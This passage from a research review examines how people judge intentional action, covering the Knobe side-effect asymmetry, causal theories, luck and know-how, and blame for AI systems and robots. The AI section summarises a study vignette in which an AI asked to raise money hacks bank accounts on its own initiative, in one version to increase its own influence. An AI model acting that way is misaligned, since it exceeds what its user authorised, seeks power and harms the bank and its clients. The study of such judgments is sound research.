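| Harmful, ten died | 8 | 7 |

The median intentionality rating in the helpful version was 5. Deaths increased blame but had no statistically significant effect on how intentional the side effect seemed. Intentionality ratings depended on whether the lieutenant expected to move his soldiers into danger or out of it. This suggests that people respond more to his state of mind than to how much there is to blame him for. However, about half of the participants gave the highest possible rating even when nobody died, so deaths could not have raised the ratings much.

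The Nazi law story is harder to explain by a wish to blame. Few participants can have wanted to condemn someone for breaking that law, but most said he broke it intentionally. The asymmetry also appears in people with brain damage that impairs emotion, so strong feelings don't seem to be necessary for it.

Blame offers a natural explanation of the bomb experiment. Both men want the same kind of success just as strongly and have the same tiny chance of it, so their attitudes and expectations give no reason to treat them differently. But one is trying to kill thousands of people, and participants may have been reluctant to say that he didn't intend to kill them.

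### Avoiding the appearance of an excuse

If a guest breaks a vase and we say that she didn't do it intentionally, we are usually excusing her. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman argued in 2004 that people call the chairman's harm intentional because denying it would sound like an excuse. On this view, people don't believe that he caused the harm intentionally, but a yes-or-no question gives them no other way to condemn him. If this is right, the asymmetry should disappear once people can state their blame separately.

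Several early attempts to remove the asymmetry between harmful and helpful side effects failed. Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood suspected that participants hadn't been able to condemn the chairman strongly enough. In 2021, they asked people to rate a longer statement saying that he didn't harm the environment intentionally, but that he did so knowingly, was morally responsible and should be blamed. People agreed with this about as much as others agreed that he didn't *help* the environment intentionally. Lindauer and Southwood concluded that they had cancelled the asymmetry.

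This follows only if people agreed with every part of the statement, including the denial at the start. Other researchers tested this in 2022 with three experiments on the harmful version of the story:

- In the first, 67 people ranked four statements that combined "intentionally" or "not intentionally" with blame or no blame. Of these, 52% put "intentionally" with blame at the top, and 21% put "not intentionally" with blame there.
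- In the second, people rated the same statements, either one of them or all four. Having the alternatives in view made no detectable difference to the ratings. Of the 50 people who saw all four, 80% agreed that he acted intentionally and deserved blame.
- In the third, 54 people first rated whether he was to blame and then whether he had harmed the environment intentionally. Not one of them blamed him but denied that he acted intentionally.

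The third experiment is the weakest of these because someone who has just condemned the chairman may not want to seem to soften that judgment. The ranking avoids this problem because the two most popular statements condemn him in the same words. On this evidence, Lindauer and Southwood have not cancelled the asymmetry.

Half of those who saw all four statements gave answers that seem contradictory. They agreed that he harmed the environment intentionally and was to blame, and also that he did not harm it intentionally but was to blame. Perhaps some took "not intentionally, but knowingly" to mean "not just intentionally", as when we say that the soup isn't warm but boiling. Or perhaps "but" led them to understand "intentionally" more narrowly, as "because he wanted to". They could then say without contradiction that he acted intentionally in one sense and not in the other.

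### Competent use or error?

Knobe argues that the asymmetry reflects competence rather than bias, partly because it appears across ages, languages and related words. But errors can be widespread too. For example, nearly everyone sees one of two equal lines as longer when the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. Hindriks notes that most researchers who call the asymmetry a bias do so because they find it puzzling, and he thinks it stops being puzzling once we understand what the concept of intentional action is for. This is a better kind of argument than pointing to how widespread the asymmetry is, though it depends on his account being right.

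Asking the same people to judge both versions of the chairman story is more informative. If the asymmetry were part of a single concept, most people should still show it when they judge both. In Nichols and Ulatowski's study, only about a third did. If the asymmetry were simply an error, most people who noticed it should correct it by calling neither side effect intentional, but about as many called both intentional as called neither intentional.

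Nichols and Ulatowski propose that "intentional" has two senses, one about knowledge and one about motive. Their proposal would explain this pattern, since people who call both side effects intentional, or neither, would be using one sense competently. Norms would then mainly influence which sense people have in mind when they read a single story, and the only remaining disagreement about competence would be whether it is reasonable to switch senses. Using the knowledge sense for harm is somewhat reasonable, because knowledge is often enough for blame but not for praise. The proposal doesn't explain the bomb experiment, in which both men have the same knowledge and the same motive to succeed.

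If norms serve only as evidence of an agent's attitude, as Uttich and Lombrozo argue, an inverse planning model could reproduce at least part of the asymmetry. It would treat norms as something agents have reason to follow and infer the chairman's attitude from his choice. On Pettit and Knobe's account, even a perfect description of his attitude would not be enough, because the model would also need to represent the attitude he ought to have.

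### Does the asymmetry reveal what the judge prefers?

If people call bad side effects intentional, researchers might be able to find out what people consider bad by asking which side effects they call intentional. Gervais, McKay and colleagues (2025) tried this with religion in *Belief in belief*, surveying 3,804 people in eight comparatively secular countries (Canada, China, Czechia, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden, the United Kingdom and Vietnam). In their story, a newspaper editor publishes an article to make money and doesn't care that it will change some readers' beliefs. In one version readers stop believing in God, and in the other they start. Participants said whether the editor *intended* to change readers' beliefs in this way.

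The odds of a "yes" were 1.42 times as high when the article created atheists as when it created believers. If 30% said yes about creating believers, about 38% would say yes about creating atheists. The odds ratio in Knobe's original chairman study, whose question used the word "intentionally", was about 15. There was almost no difference in Vietnam. Atheists showed much the same asymmetry as other participants, and Gervais and colleagues concluded that even atheists may intuitively prefer religious belief to atheism.

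*Intention judgments are not a reliable measure of intuitive preferences* (Quillien, 2025), a letter to the same journal, *PNAS*, objects that the inference leads to absurd results elsewhere. Applied to the Nazi law story, it would imply that people prefer sending others to concentration camps. Quillien also cites a study in which a character prevents a nuclear explosion by guessing a ten-digit code. People said that he prevented it intentionally, but they did not say that someone who won a lottery with an equally lucky guess won it intentionally. Here the inference would imply that people prefer nuclear explosions.

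In *Reply to Quillien*, Gervais, McKay and colleagues (2025) agreed that many factors can produce such asymmetries and noted that they had already discussed the Nazi example. Participants might have been responding to a social norm in favour of religion rather than their own preference, but Gervais and colleagues considered this less likely because such norms are presumably weak in secular countries. They also cited their earlier research, in which even atheists tended to associate serious immorality with atheists.

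That earlier research gives their conclusion some independent support, but the editor story adds little. People can know a norm without sharing it, so a norm would directly explain why atheists and believers answered alike. If answers depended on each person's own preferences, we would expect the two groups to differ unless atheists share the believers' preference, which is what the study was supposed to find out. The two articles may also have seemed different in other ways. Participants could have imagined that an article that destroys people's faith was about something terrible, such as a church scandal.

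## Is acting intentionally a matter of one's wishes causing the outcome?

Quillien and German think people judge that someone did X intentionally to the extent that the person's attitude to X caused X, in the way that attitudes usually cause things. When Anne opens a window to let in the sun, the sun comes in because she wanted it to, so she let it in intentionally. The attitude can also be negative or indifferent, so the theory also covers the chairman who doesn't care about the environment.

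The condition about how attitudes usually cause things addresses a problem that the philosopher Donald Davidson raised for causal theories of action. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. His wish causes the man to fall, but he doesn't drop him intentionally. Davidson required the wish to cause the outcome "in the right way" but had no theory of what that way is. Quillien and German propose that people expect attitudes to work through decisions. An attitude, together with the agent's beliefs, makes some options look better than others, and the agent chooses among them, whereas the climber never chose to let go.

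### When does a wish count as the cause?

If lightning starts a forest fire, the fire would not have happened without the lightning, but it would not have happened without oxygen in the air either. People still say that the lightning caused it. Quillien (2020), in *When do we think that X caused Y?*, explains this with a model in which people imagine many ways the situation could have gone, with likely ones coming up more often. In each imagined case, they change the possible cause, leave everything else alone and see what happens to the effect:

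strength of the cause = average of (change in effect / change in cause) × (spread of cause / spread of effect)

The spread is the standard deviation across the imagined cases. If nothing else influences both the cause and the effect, the result is the correlation between them. Nearly every forest we imagine has oxygen and most aren't burning, so oxygen correlates only weakly with fire.

Suppose a marksman wants to hit a target in half of the imagined cases and never hits it in the others. If he hits it in a proportion s of the cases where he wants to, the correlation between wanting and hitting is √(s / (2 − s)). This is 0.95 for an expert who hits the target 95% of the time, and 0.16 for a novice who hits it 5% of the time. The novice's lucky shot would not have happened if he hadn't wanted to hit the target, but his wish is a weak cause because it rarely leads to a hit. The theory can therefore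 explain why people don't call a fluke intentional, even though it doesn't include skill as a separate component of the concept of acting intentionally.

Quillien tested the measure on existing data from a game in which Joe draws a ball from each of two boxes. When Joe needed the right colour from both boxes to win, the measure predicted people's causal ratings better than any rival formula. When one was enough, it did about as well as the best rival. The measure has a known flaw. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first, it counts Billy's rock as partly causing the bottle to break, because his rock would have made a difference in other imagined cases.

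### What a normal chairman would have done

People also tend to imagine cases in which everyone behaves as they should. If a car runs a red light and hits another, we think about what would have happened if it had stopped, not if the other driver had waited at a green light. Similarly, people who think that a chairman ought to care about the environment will imagine one who does. That chairman would stop a programme that harms the environment, so the real chairman's indifference made a difference to the outcome. But he would go ahead with a programme that helps the environment, just as the real chairman did, so in that case the indifference made no difference.

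Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' test, which classifies the harm as unintended, depends on what the chairman would do if there were no harm. Quillien and German's test depends on what he would do if he had the attitude people expect of him. The two tests are compatible because the first is about what he intended and the second is about what he did intentionally.

### Do the two judgments go together?

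If the theory is right, people should call an outcome intentional when they think the agent's attitude caused it. Quillien and German tested this in six online studies. In the simplest study, 195 people read 19 sentences about Anne, such as "Anne was sweating" and "Anne watered her new plants". Half rated how intentional each event was, and the other half rated how much it depended on whether she wanted it to happen. The two groups' average ratings for each sentence correlated at 0.96.

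The table shows average ratings from four of the other studies. The scale runs from 1 to 7, except in the chairman study, where it runs from 1 to 9.

| Situation | Participants | The agent's attitude caused it | The agent did it intentionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice recognizes Bob and runs him over | 201 in both versions | 6.17 | 6.78 |
| Alice runs Bob over without knowing who he is | | 3.48 | 2.76 |
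| The agent succeeds after expecting to fail | 66 | 4.88 | 4.64 |
| The chairman harms the environment | 198 in both versions | 7.23 | 7.26 |
| The chairman helps the environment | | 4.42 | 3.06 |
| A chip cools the room when an employee asks in thought | 263 in both versions | 5.22 | 5.26 |
| A chip cools the room when it detects that an employee would like this | | 4.64 | 3.15 |

Alice is driving to buy a gun to kill Bob when he steps into the road. In the second version of the story, she brakes too late and kills him. Her wish to kill him was still necessary for his death, because she would not have been driving there without it, but participants were reluctant to say that the wish caused his death.

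The agents who expected to fail include a man who pulls the trigger of a rifle he believes is empty. Participants gave an average rating of only 2.24 to the statement that these agents believed they would succeed, but rated the outcomes as moderately intentional. A standard belief condition would rule out counting these outcomes as intentional. The causal theory only requires the agent to think that the action makes the outcome a little more likely.

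The ratings may match simply because participants treated the two statements as the same question, since "Bob died because of Alice's desire to kill Bob" sounds a lot like "Alice killed Bob intentionally". The chip study is the best evidence against this explanation. When the chip detected an employee's wish without a request, people mostly agreed that the room got cooler because he wanted it to, but not that he cooled it intentionally. The wish had its effect without a decision, as in the climber's case.

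The remaining study tested a prediction that other theories don't make. A university committee has two members. Mr A almost always votes yes to funding requests and Mr B almost always votes no, but today both vote yes and a professor gets new computers. In one version, both have to vote yes for the request to pass. In the other, a single yes is enough.

If we assume that A votes yes 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, independently, we can calculate how strongly each vote correlates with approval:

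| Rule | Member | Correlation with approval | His wish caused it | He did it intentionally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must vote yes | A | 0.10 | 4.58 | 5.22 |
| Both must vote yes | B | 0.94 | 5.57 | 5.67 |
| One yes is enough | A | 0.94 | 4.95 | 5.39 |
| One yes is enough | B | 0.10 | 4.20 | 4.83 |

When both have to agree, approval nearly always depends on B, because A will vote yes anyway. When one yes is enough, approval nearly always depends on A. Participants' ratings followed this pattern, so B's unusual vote made his action seem more intentional when both had to agree and less intentional when one yes was enough.

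This reversal is the strongest evidence for the theory, because it is hard to see why anyone would expect it without thinking about causation. It also counts against the view that norm violations seem intentional because they reveal more about the agent. Participants thought B's vote showed more about what mattered to him than A's did (6.07 against 4.49), but they thought so under both rules.

The result has limits too. B did something unusual but not wrong, so someone who explains the chairman's case by what he *ought* to care about can reply that the vote is a different kind of case. The intentionality ratings also differ by only about half a point, much less than the correlations would suggest. Participants seem to have based their judgments mostly on the fact that both men wanted the professor to get her computers and voted for it. Finally, the researchers excluded about a third of their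 199 recruits, who had failed attention or comprehension checks.

### Luck without skill

Luck offers another way to test the theory, since it can weaken the connection between a wish and an outcome without changing the agent's mental state. *Luck and intentional action* (Quillien, 2026) reviews experiments by Ericson and others in which children get gumballs from machines. Billy and Suzy both want a pink gumball and both get one, but Suzy's machine gave her better odds. People are more willing to say that Suzy got a pink gumball intentionally than that Billy did, although getting one takes no skill.

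The agent's other options also matter. Suppose Billy has only one machine, in which 90% of the gumballs are pink, while Suzy can choose between that machine and one in which 90% are grey. Both use the mostly pink machine and get a pink gumball. If Billy had wanted grey, he would still have had to use that machine and would probably have got pink, whereas Suzy would have used the other machine. If people imagine each child wanting pink half the time and grey half the time, the correlation between wanting pink and getting it is 0 for Billy and 0.8 for Suzy. People do judge Suzy's choice to be more intentional.

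Quillien then tested a new prediction on 142 people. Liz wants a green gumball and presses the button marked G, which normally dispenses from a mostly green container. She either knows what the buttons do or picks one at random. The machine either works properly or, because of a mix-up, uses a mostly purple container, but she always gets green. If she picked G at random, her wish had little to do with the choice, so whether G was a good button to press should matter less when people judge whether she got green intentionally.

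The results fit this prediction. Participants gave higher ratings of intentional action when the machine worked than when it didn't (4.65 against 3.14), and the difference was larger when Liz knew what the buttons did. Ratings of whether she got a green gumball *because* she wanted to showed the same pattern, but ratings of whether she knew how to get one, or whether pressing G made one more likely, did not.

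Across the twelve conditions in Quillien's three studies, average ratings of intentional action correlated at 0.98 with causal ratings. But in the statistical analyses, causal judgments accounted for only 45 to 64% of the experimental effects on intentionality ratings. The rest may be due to imprecise measurement of causal judgments, or luck may also affect intentionality ratings in some other way. The analyses also assume that causal judgments influence judgments of intentional action and not the reverse.

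### Killing Bill without opening box eight

Joan wants to kill Bill. She pulls a lever that opens one of ten boxes at random. Only box eight contains poison, and it opens, killing Bill. Joan seems to have killed Bill intentionally but not to have opened box eight intentionally, even though Bill dies only if box eight opens. This is a version of *Kraemer's puzzle*, named after a philosopher who wrote about such cases in 1978.

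Quillien's explanation is that the two wishes made different contributions. If Joan hadn't wanted Bill dead, she would have left the lever alone. If she had wanted to open box three instead of box eight, she would have pulled the same lever, and box eight might have opened anyway.

This works only if people imagine the right alternative. Joan wants box eight open because she wants Bill dead, so someone could just as well imagine her without either wish, and then she wouldn't pull the lever. The theory needs to explain why people don't imagine that.

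Quillien tested the puzzle on 673 people, using two other stories. In one, Joan's lever fires an arrow down one of ten paths at random, and Bill is at the end of path eight. In the other, Sally pushes a button on a game show and wins a car if the machine happens to pick a green ball. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Judgment | Killing Bill | Sending the arrow down path eight | Winning the car | Getting the green ball |
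|---|---|---|---|---|
| She did it intentionally | 6.01 | 2.62 | 2.70 | 2.20 |
| It happened because she wanted it to | 5.39 | 2.68 | 2.22 | 2.20 |
| She knows how to do it | 5.01 | 2.13 | 4.36 | 2.88 |

The causal ratings fit the murder story well but not the game show. Sally would not have pushed the button if she hadn't wanted the car, so by the reasoning about Joan, people should say that she won it because she wanted to. They firmly denied this. They also saw winning the car as slightly more intentional than getting the green ball, and causal judgments can't explain this difference because they did not differ between the two outcomes. Varghese and Henne (2025) also tested the causal explanation in *Is there a Simple Explanation for the Kraemer Effect?*, and Quillien reports that they found similar results.

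### Knowing how

In *The Know-How Solution to Kraemer's Puzzle*, Pavese and Henne propose that people call an outcome intentional partly because they think the agent knew how to bring it about. Joan knows a way to kill Bill, by getting the arrow down path eight, but she knows no reliable way to get it there.

They tested this with a game show in which Jane pushes a button that opens one of ten doors, and she wins a car if door three opens. Participants rated statements from −50 (strongly disagree) to 50 (strongly agree).

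| What participants read about the button | Won the car intentionally | Opened door three intentionally |
|---|---|---|
| It always opens door three, and Jane knows this | 43 | 44 |
| It always opens door three, but Jane doesn't know this | −8 | −20 |

The second row is hard for the causal theory to explain. Jane pushed the button because she wanted the car, and pushing it was certain to win it, so her wish was a strong and reliable cause. Quillien suggests that people imagine the show as it is supposed to work, with a random button, and so still see her success as lucky. That may be right, but it is a guess made after seeing the result. The low rating for the door is easier to explain, because if Jane had wanted door five, she would have pushed the same button and door three would still have opened.

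The know-how account also has difficulties. In another experiment, with 598 people, telling Jane about the button raised the ratings for both the car and the door but did not detectably reduce the difference between them. In the story about the arrow, telling Joan that the lever always fires down path eight did reduce the difference, from 58 points to 25. Know-how can't explain the effect of the gumball mix-up, since participants thought Liz knew how to get a green gumball whether or not the machine worked. It also doesn't explain why murder seems so much more intentional than winning a prize. Pavese and Henne's participants gave the two similar ratings for know-how (18 and 13) but very different ratings for intentional action (32 and −11), and Pavese and Henne accept that moral considerations play a part.

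*Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action* (Pavese, Henne and Beddor, 2023) tests cases in which an agent's belief is true by luck. A desert guide sees what looks like water and leads her group towards it. In one version she sees a mirage, but there happens to be a pool in the same direction. Participants were much less willing to say that she brought the group to water intentionally in this version (−11, compared with 28 when she saw the pool itself), or that she knew how to.

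The causal theory can also explain this, because her wish to find water would usually have led the group to dry sand. It also fits a story from the same paper about Alvin, who wants to lose his company's lottery because the prize is a cruise. He picks a number and loses, as nearly always happens, and he would have lost even if he had wanted to win. In a second version, he knows the winning number and picks a different one, so the result depends on what he wants. Agreement that he lost intentionally was 2 in the first version and 44 in the second.

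### The guessed password

A story by Thomas Nadelhoffer is much harder for the causal theory to explain. In it, a man stops a reactor from exploding by guessing a ten-digit password. People call his success intentional, but they don't call a man's lottery win intentional, even though the chance of success is one in ten billion in both stories. If we treat the two men like the marksman, the correlation between wish and outcome is below 0.00001 for both. Saying that people focus on abnormal wishes doesn't help, because it is normal to want to prevent a nuclear explosion.

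Quillien finds it fairly intuitive that there was no explosion *because* the man wanted to prevent one, but admits that current models of causal judgment don't easily explain this. Know-how doesn't obviously explain the difference between the two cases either. Pavese and Henne argue that people don't think anyone can know how to win a lottery, but the lottery player knows as much about his machine as the other man knows about the reactor. Both know that they have to type in the right ten digits.

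Another of Knobe's stories raises a similar problem. Jake is a poor shot who fires at his aunt to inherit her money. His shot goes wild but kills her, and most people say that he killed her intentionally. Quillien and German suggest that his wish counts as a strong cause because it is immoral, so people readily imagine him without it. They admit that the models don't show whether this outweighs his luck. If Jake succeeds 5% of the time and his aunt never dies otherwise, it can't outweigh his luck on the correlation measure, because the correlation rises only from 0.16 to at most 0.22, however rarely people imagine him having the wish. People may call the killing intentional partly because they think a person is easier to hit than a bull's-eye.

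Quillien gave 198 people this story and the one about the target. Jake's skill made less difference to their judgments about the killing than to those about the target shot, both on whether he acted intentionally and on whether his wish caused the result. So there is considerably better evidence that judgments of intentional action follow causal judgments than that causal judgments are correlations across imagined cases.

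### Are causal judgments moral judgments too?

The causal theory explains the chairman's case only by assuming that people have views about what he ought to care about. If those views affect what people see as a cause, morality still affects what they count as intentional, through their judgments about causes. People who attribute the asymmetry to a wish to blame can say that this wish distorts judgments about causes too.

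Houlihan, Xiao and Phillips (2024) provide some evidence against the idea that a wish to blame explains people's causal judgments, in *Contextual dependence of the Knobe effect*. They wrote eight stories in which an agent doesn't care about a side effect, and varied whether the effect was good or bad, whether the agent broke a norm, and whether doing nothing would have turned out well or badly. When doing nothing would have turned out well, agents who broke a norm and caused harm got higher causal ratings than those who did good. But when doing nothing would have turned out badly, agents who followed a norm and did good got the higher ratings. A wish to blame can't explain this second result, because those agents did nothing wrong.

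Houlihan and colleagues report ratings of what the agents caused, not of what they did intentionally. Asking people what the agents in the same stories did intentionally would be a good test of Quillien and German's theory. Suppose an agent follows a norm and thereby prevents a bad outcome without caring about it. The agent's action affected the outcome, but the agent's indifference did not, because someone who cared would have done the same thing. If the theory is right, people should say that this agent caused the good outcome but did not bring it about intentionally.

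## Do people judge the intentions of AI systems as they judge those of humans?

The agents in the experiments described so far were human, apart from some cartoon figures in mazes. When an AI system or a robot does the same thing as a person, people often consider the act about as wrong but blame the machine less. They also readily agree that a robot knew what it was doing, though it is less clear whether they mean this literally.

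Much of this research predates 2025, and participants had to imagine a machine that makes its own decisions. Many people now use AI systems to write or to carry out tasks, so the older results may no longer describe how people judge the intentions of AI systems.

### An AI that hacks a bank

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave people in the UK and the US a story about Henry Brown, who asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". He doesn't suggest anything illegal. The AI considers various options and decides to hack hundreds of bank accounts, which costs the bank and its clients millions of dollars.

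Participants rated Brown and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how much each had caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen what happened. In the first study, with 50 people, the AI got higher ratings than Brown on all three, including 78 to 45 for blame. Of the explanations participants gave for their ratings, 26% mentioned intent or foresight and 20% mentioned autonomy.

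In a second study, about 160 people each read one of three versions of the story. In the first, Brown tells the AI to get the money by breaking into bank accounts, so he sets both the goal and the means. The second is the original story. In the third, Brown tells the AI only that he wants to raise money for a political campaign. The AI concludes that money would increase its own influence, and hacks the bank for that reason.

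| What Brown chose | Cause: Brown | Cause: AI | Blame: Brown | Blame: AI | Foresight: Brown | Foresight: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and means | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 | 81 | 52 |
| Goal only | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 | 42 | 69 |
| Neither | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 | 41 | 69 |

The AI does the hacking in every version, but people blamed it more than Brown only when it had chosen the means itself. Whether it had also chosen the goal made almost no difference. This is a little surprising, because an AI that wants power for itself has a worse aim than one trying to fulfil a request. Brown's blame score of 49 is also odd when he had only talked about his plans. In the version where he orders the hacking, the story calls him "a malicious user", which may have added to his blame.

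Participants also rated how likely the losses would have been without Brown or without the AI. When the AI chose the means, they thought the losses would have been less likely without the AI (19) than without Brown (41), which fits the idea that people judge causes by the difference they make. But when Brown ordered the hacking, the ratings were nearly equal (22 without the AI, 24 without Brown), and participants still considered him much more of a cause than the AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an obedient AI as a mechanism that passes on the user's choice.

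### Swapping the roles

Carro and Lagnado ran a third study to find out whether people judge a human and an AI alike for the same conduct. They reversed the roles, so that the AI gives the instruction and the human hacks the bank. The table compares blame for each role across the two studies.

| What the agent did | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the other to hack the bank | 87 | 57 |
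| Hacked the bank on the other's orders | 87 | 47 |
| Asked the other only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Was asked for money and chose to hack the bank | 94 | 74 |

People blamed the human more than the AI in every role, and also rated the human as more of a cause. The difference in blame was largest when the agent was following orders. Carro and Lagnado attribute this to autonomy. A human can refuse to rob a bank, so one who goes along with it probably shares the aim. People may doubt that an AI is as free to refuse.

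Studies in which everyone is human give this explanation some support. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, participants judged the second person in a chain of events to be more of a cause than the first, and more to blame. When a human orders an AI to hack a bank, the human gets more blame, so being closer to the harm evidently isn't enough to attract more blame. But an AI that chose to hack the bank by itself still got 20 points less blame than a human who did so, which autonomy can't explain unless participants doubted that the AI's choice was really its own.

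*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found no such difference. In its stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions, people blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, and they blamed humans and machines about equally. This fits the original bank story, where only the AI breaks the law, but not the version where Brown orders the hacking. In that version both break the law, yet people blame Brown far more.

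### Adding a developer

In Carro and Lagnado's fourth study, the story also mentions the company that built the AI. In the version where Brown orders the hacking, the company found in tests that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the version where Brown only asks for money, the company skipped the tests. Participants saw the company as about as much of a cause as Brown in the first version, and about as much of a cause as the AI in the second.

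Mentioning the company lowered the ratings for Brown, especially when he had only asked for money, but hardly changed those for the AI. Brown's ratings fell even though he now also left the AI unsupervised, which should have counted against him. In Meier and colleagues' third study, by contrast, more blame for one agent meant less for the other, whether the agents were human or not.

Ratings of Brown also fell when the researchers left the company out and described the AI as two components, a language model that plans the hacking and a tool that carries it out. When he had only asked for money, his blame rating dropped from 50 to 28, although his conduct was the same. How much people blame a person therefore seems to depend on who or what else they could blame.

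The ratings of the two components are hard to explain by intention. Participants blamed the tool more than the language model (79 against 70), even though the model worked out the steps and directed the tool, and so would be the better candidate for the planner of the crime. They may have given more weight to carrying out the theft than to planning it, although the story also said that the tool acted autonomously.

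None of these studies asked whether the AI intended the theft. Carro and Lagnado assumed that whichever agent did the hacking intended to, but they acknowledge that this may be less clear than they supposed, for example because an AI might suspect that someone is testing it.

### What the robot knew

In an older experiment, Stuart and Kneer (2021, *Guilty Artificial Minds*) did ask about states of mind. They told 513 Americans about Jarvis, who pollutes the groundwater by using a new fertilizer on a potato field. The story varied in whether Jarvis was an employee, a company or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, which can make its own decisions", whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and whether the weather made it harmful.

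Participants judged the act equally wrong regardless of what kind of agent Jarvis was. With the effects of the other factors set aside, Jarvis's knowledge accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame, and the kind of agent for about 4%. When Jarvis knew about the pollution, people agreed that Jarvis knew, but on average disagreed that Jarvis wanted to pollute the water. They distinguished knowing from wanting in much the same way for the robot and the human.

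The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term *intentional stance* for treating things as though they had beliefs and desires. If a self-driving car signals, we can say that it "wants" to change lanes because this is the easiest way to predict what it will do, without believing that it wants anything. Stuart and Kneer tested whether participants were talking about the robot in this way. They showed participants four statements together: that Jarvis knew, "knew" (in quotation marks), had information or was aware that the water would be polluted. If people were speaking loosely, they should have preferred the more cautious statements for the robot, but they didn't. Stuart and Kneer conclude that people really ascribe knowledge to it.

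That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The story states "Jarvis knows this", so participants who agreed that the robot knew may just have been remembering what they had read. They also rated each statement separately and could agree with all four, so they never had to choose between a literal and a cautious description.

Unexpectedly, when Jarvis knew about the pollution, participants blamed the robot less if the water made people ill than if nobody was hurt. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when damage occurs, people want to find a human who can answer for it, and so play down the machine's guilt. There is fairly strong evidence that the outcome affects blame for robots differently from blame for humans and companies. The evidence that people also play down what the robot knew is much weaker, because the main analysis of the knowledge ratings detected no such difference.

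Philosophers worry about *responsibility gaps*, cases where a machine does harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, people in the US, Japan and Germany judged a pilot's action about equally wrong whether the pilot was a robot or a human. They held the human more responsible, by 0.62 standard deviations in the US, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. But the robot's average responsibility rating was above the midpoint, so many people evidently don't find it absurd to hold a machine responsible.

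### Side effects

The fertilizer story resembles the one about the chairman because the pollution is a side effect. But it has no version in which the side effect is helpful, and Stuart and Kneer didn't ask whether Jarvis polluted the water intentionally, so the story can't show whether the side-effect asymmetry extends to machines.

*You Did That on Purpose!* (2024) compared how people judge a human, a humanoid robot and an android, which looks more like a person than the humanoid does. People judged harmful and helpful side effects differently for the human and the android, but the study found no such asymmetry for the humanoid. The paper concludes that the asymmetry matters more as robots become more human-like. That is plausible, but the study may have missed an asymmetry for the humanoid that was only slightly smaller than the one for the android.

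Being human-like could matter for different reasons. People may call harm intentional because they think the agent ought to have cared about it, and they may not think an obvious machine ought to care about anything. Or they may call it intentional because they want to blame someone, and see less point in blaming a machine. The study also tested existing explanations of the asymmetry, and none accounted for it in the android's case.

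According to *The Group Knobe Effect*, the asymmetry extends to groups: whether a side effect is good or bad influences people's willingness to attribute intentions to them. But groups consist of people, so we can't infer from this what people would say about an AI system without a body. An experiment could easily replace the chairman with an AI system that runs a company, and ask participants whether the system harmed or helped the environment intentionally.

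### Robots in dilemmas

People may also hold robots to different norms than humans, so their verdicts could differ even when they attribute the same intention to both. In 2015, Bertram Malle and others compared how people judged a robot and a human who could each sacrifice one person to save four. According to *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, participants found the sacrifice more permissible for the robot, and far fewer thought it wrong. They blamed the human considerably more for acting than for doing nothing, but blamed the robot almost as much for doing nothing as for acting.

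The robot's appearance affects this difference. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) again found that people blame robots more for inaction and humans more for action. In their review of this work, Stuart and Kneer report that people blamed a humanoid robot about as much as a human, but blamed a mechanical-looking robot and an AI in a box more than a human for not making the sacrifice. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) found similar patterns of blame for robots in the US and Japan.

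Different norms may not be the reason. In another experiment by Komatsu and others, neither the kind of agent nor its choice affected how wrong people found the conduct. In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz used a dilemma about a missile strike and concluded that people apply the same norms to humans and machines but blame them to different degrees. For example, people might excuse a human who can't bring himself to kill but see no reason for a machine to hesitate.

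These experiments also don't show whether people distinguish means from side effects in a machine's plan. Testing this would require putting a robot at the switch in both the side-track and loop-track cases. If people care only about how many lives a robot saves, they should judge both cases alike.

### Do people mean it literally?

Someone who says that an AI "meant" to rob a bank may believe that it had an intention. They may instead be adopting the intentional stance, and would take the statement back if pressed. Or they may be using "meant" to indicate who should answer for the theft.

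Some evidence suggests that people don't mean such statements literally. In a study by Banks that Stuart and Kneer review, participants attributed mental states equally to robots and humans that behaved alike. But when Banks asked them directly whether a particular robot had a mind, about 60% said no. Asking directly seems more informative than putting "knew" in quotation marks. Researchers could also make people choose one description of what the AI did, as *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* did with human agents.

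Another approach is to ask people what the AI will do next. Datteri (2026) points out that questionnaires about robots usually measure whether people describe robots in mental terms, but not whether they expect robots to behave rationally. Participants who think the AI was aiming for money should expect it to try something else when the bank blocks its access, while those who call the theft intentional only to assign responsibility have no reason to expect this. But predictions can't show whether people believe the AI has a mind, since someone who merely takes the intentional stance toward it would make the same predictions.

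Researchers can test whether people's ratings of an AI's *intention* partly reflect how they assign responsibility by varying who else they could blame. If people rate the AI's intention lower after hearing about a negligent developer, their ratings depend on more than what they think was going on in the AI. In Carro and Lagnado's study, the developer made little difference to how much people saw the AI as a cause. This is weak evidence against the responsibility explanation, because the same test still needs to be done for intention.

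Brain responses could also provide evidence, because people have less control over them than over their answers. *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces* reports that emotional information about a robot can make it seem more intentional, both in people's ratings and in their automatic brain responses. This suggests that describing a robot as intentional is more than a deliberate choice of words. But people can reject an automatic impression on reflection, as they do when they see a face in a cloud.

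## Do language models judge intentions as people do?

Researchers increasingly use language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, in place of human participants. Others use them to judge conduct, for instance to screen posts for abuse or to score another model's replies. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examines bias in this kind of scoring.

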